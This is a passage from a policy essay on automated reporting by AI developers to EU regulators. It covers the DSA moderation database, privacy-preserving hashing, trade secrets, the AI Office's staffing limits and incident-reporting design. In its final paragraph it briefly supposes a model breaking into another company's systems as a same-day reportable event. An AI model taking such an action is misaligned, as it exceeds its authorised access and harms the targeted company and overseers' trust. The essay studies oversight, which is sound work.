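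The EU's database of content-moderation decisions is the closest of the three to a data stream from a technology company. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms other than small firms must send the Commission a machine-readable statement of reasons "without undue delay" whenever they remove or restrict a user's content. The largest platforms began in September 2023 and the rest in February 2024. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed the first 100 days and counted 353 million statements from eight social networks, or about 3.5 million a day. They found many inconsistent records, most of all from X.

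There is little sign that this stream has sped up enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million, two years later. The fine concerned X's paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, not the statements in the database. The act does not define what number or pattern of statements would be a breach, so an entry does not lead to a penalty by itself the way an excess ton of sulphur dioxide does. The database has been more useful to researchers, who can compare platforms that previously published incompatible figures.

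An AI developer's data stream could end up like the power stations' or the social networks'. If a regulator set limits in advance, such as a minimum refusal rate on certain tests, the data could lead directly to a consequence. Without limits, the regulator would have a large archive that somebody had to search.

### Privacy, secrecy and security

Much of a useful data stream, such as version codes, deployment times and results on fixed prompts, contains nothing about users. Incident counts carry more privacy risk, because a count of one, with a date and a place, might identify somebody. A company could reduce that risk by rounding small numbers or reporting them for larger areas. The moderation database has a stricter rule, which forbids platforms from including personal data in their statements.

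Raw chats are harder to handle, because privacy law can require a company to delete records that an investigator would want kept. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* would leave prompts, transcripts and personal data with the company and store only hashes outside it. An official with grounds to request a transcript could then check that it matched the hash. Hashes can still reveal short messages, because anyone can hash a list of likely ones and look for a match. Adding a random string to each message before hashing it prevents this.

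A signature or a hash shows that a record has not changed since someone made it, not that the record was true or complete at the time.

Companies would also worry about trade secrets. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on who controls the computers that run AI, points out that telemetry reveals how and when people use a system and where its workloads run. A deployment log would show a rival how fast a developer tests and replaces its models. Since Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, its traffic figures could also be valuable to share traders. The paper proposes attaching rules to the data that specify who may see each measurement, for how long, in what geographic detail and for what purpose. In its example, a data centre shares the carbon intensity of its region's electricity but withholds the power consumption of each site. An AI developer could similarly send the AI Office the time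 and type of every change, but withhold the text of a new system prompt until an official asked for it.

Regulators would have to protect what they collect. The European Commission detected an attack on its own systems on 22 October 2026 and took several applications offline. Four weeks later it confirmed that the attackers had used AI, and investigators had still not established whether anyone's records were exposed (Teige, 2026, *EU Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack*). A central file of which safety tests each model fails would help anyone who wanted to misuse those models. That is an argument for keeping only codes, dates and hashes in a central record and leaving the details with the companies, though officials would then have to request the details and wait for them.

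### Who would read the data

If a system changes every 28 days on average, officials who received data about it daily and used the data at once would have current information 98% of the time. If they took a month to look at each day's data, that share would fall to 34%, close to the 30% they would get from a quarterly report read on arrival. Almost all the benefit of automated reporting therefore depends on how quickly officials read the data.

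The AI Office has few people to monitor AI companies. It employs more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit has grown, as Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. But the office sent its August requests for information to more than 30 companies, so the unit has little more than one person per company. The New York Times found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

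Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise its enforcement team from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders. Until then, the article says, the EU AI Office will probably respond mostly to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, though it has no AI law to enforce. One explanation for the difference, quoted in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, is that the office needs rare specialists who hold European citizenship and are willing to live in Brussels.

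Outside tracking alone could occupy five or six of these people full time. If suspected changes were as common across all 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter as in the study by Chauvin and colleagues, a regulator would receive about 610 alerts a year, and this estimate allows two working days for each. The office could reduce the work by following only the models with systemic risk, but it would then miss changes at hosting companies running downloadable models, where most of the changes in the study occurred.

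Software can do much of the first sorting by discarding every alert that matches an entry in a company's log and whose tests show no shift, and passing on the rest. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* warns companies that monitoring is not enough unless each alert goes to a named person with a set route for escalating it. A regulator needs the same arrangement, and a deadline for its reply would help. The EU's seven-day limit for high-risk systems doesn't apply when a problem involves a general-purpose model.

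In an open letter of November 2026, campaigners called for the capacity to verify companies' claims. The stream described above would give the EU part of that capacity. It would help officials check test results, especially on prompts the regulator chose, but they would need records from data centres to check claims about computing power. According to Uuk, the letter also supports Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. If such a body pooled outside measurements, countries would not each have to hire people to watch the same endpoints.

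Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. American nuclear regulation uses both resident inspectors at the plants and a data link for emergencies. An on-site inspector could ask an engineer what an odd log entry meant and get an answer that day, and could look at internal models that no outsider can query. But each team would need the same few specialists the AI Office is already struggling to hire.

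The regulator may not be the best recipient for all of the data. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems rarely both teach people about safety and hold companies to account, because companies and employees report less when they fear a fine. In aviation, NASA runs the voluntary reporting system on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines. NASA can promise anonymity and cannot punish anyone. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may avoid collecting reports that could make its own work look bad.

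AI data could be divided in a similar way. The regulator would receive the deployment log and the test results, which it needs to enforce the law, and a separate institute would receive detailed accounts of near misses. This would add a further delay when a warning reached the institute first, because the institute would have to pass it on to the officials with the power to act. An agreed list of events that the institute must report to them the same day, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, could limit that delay.
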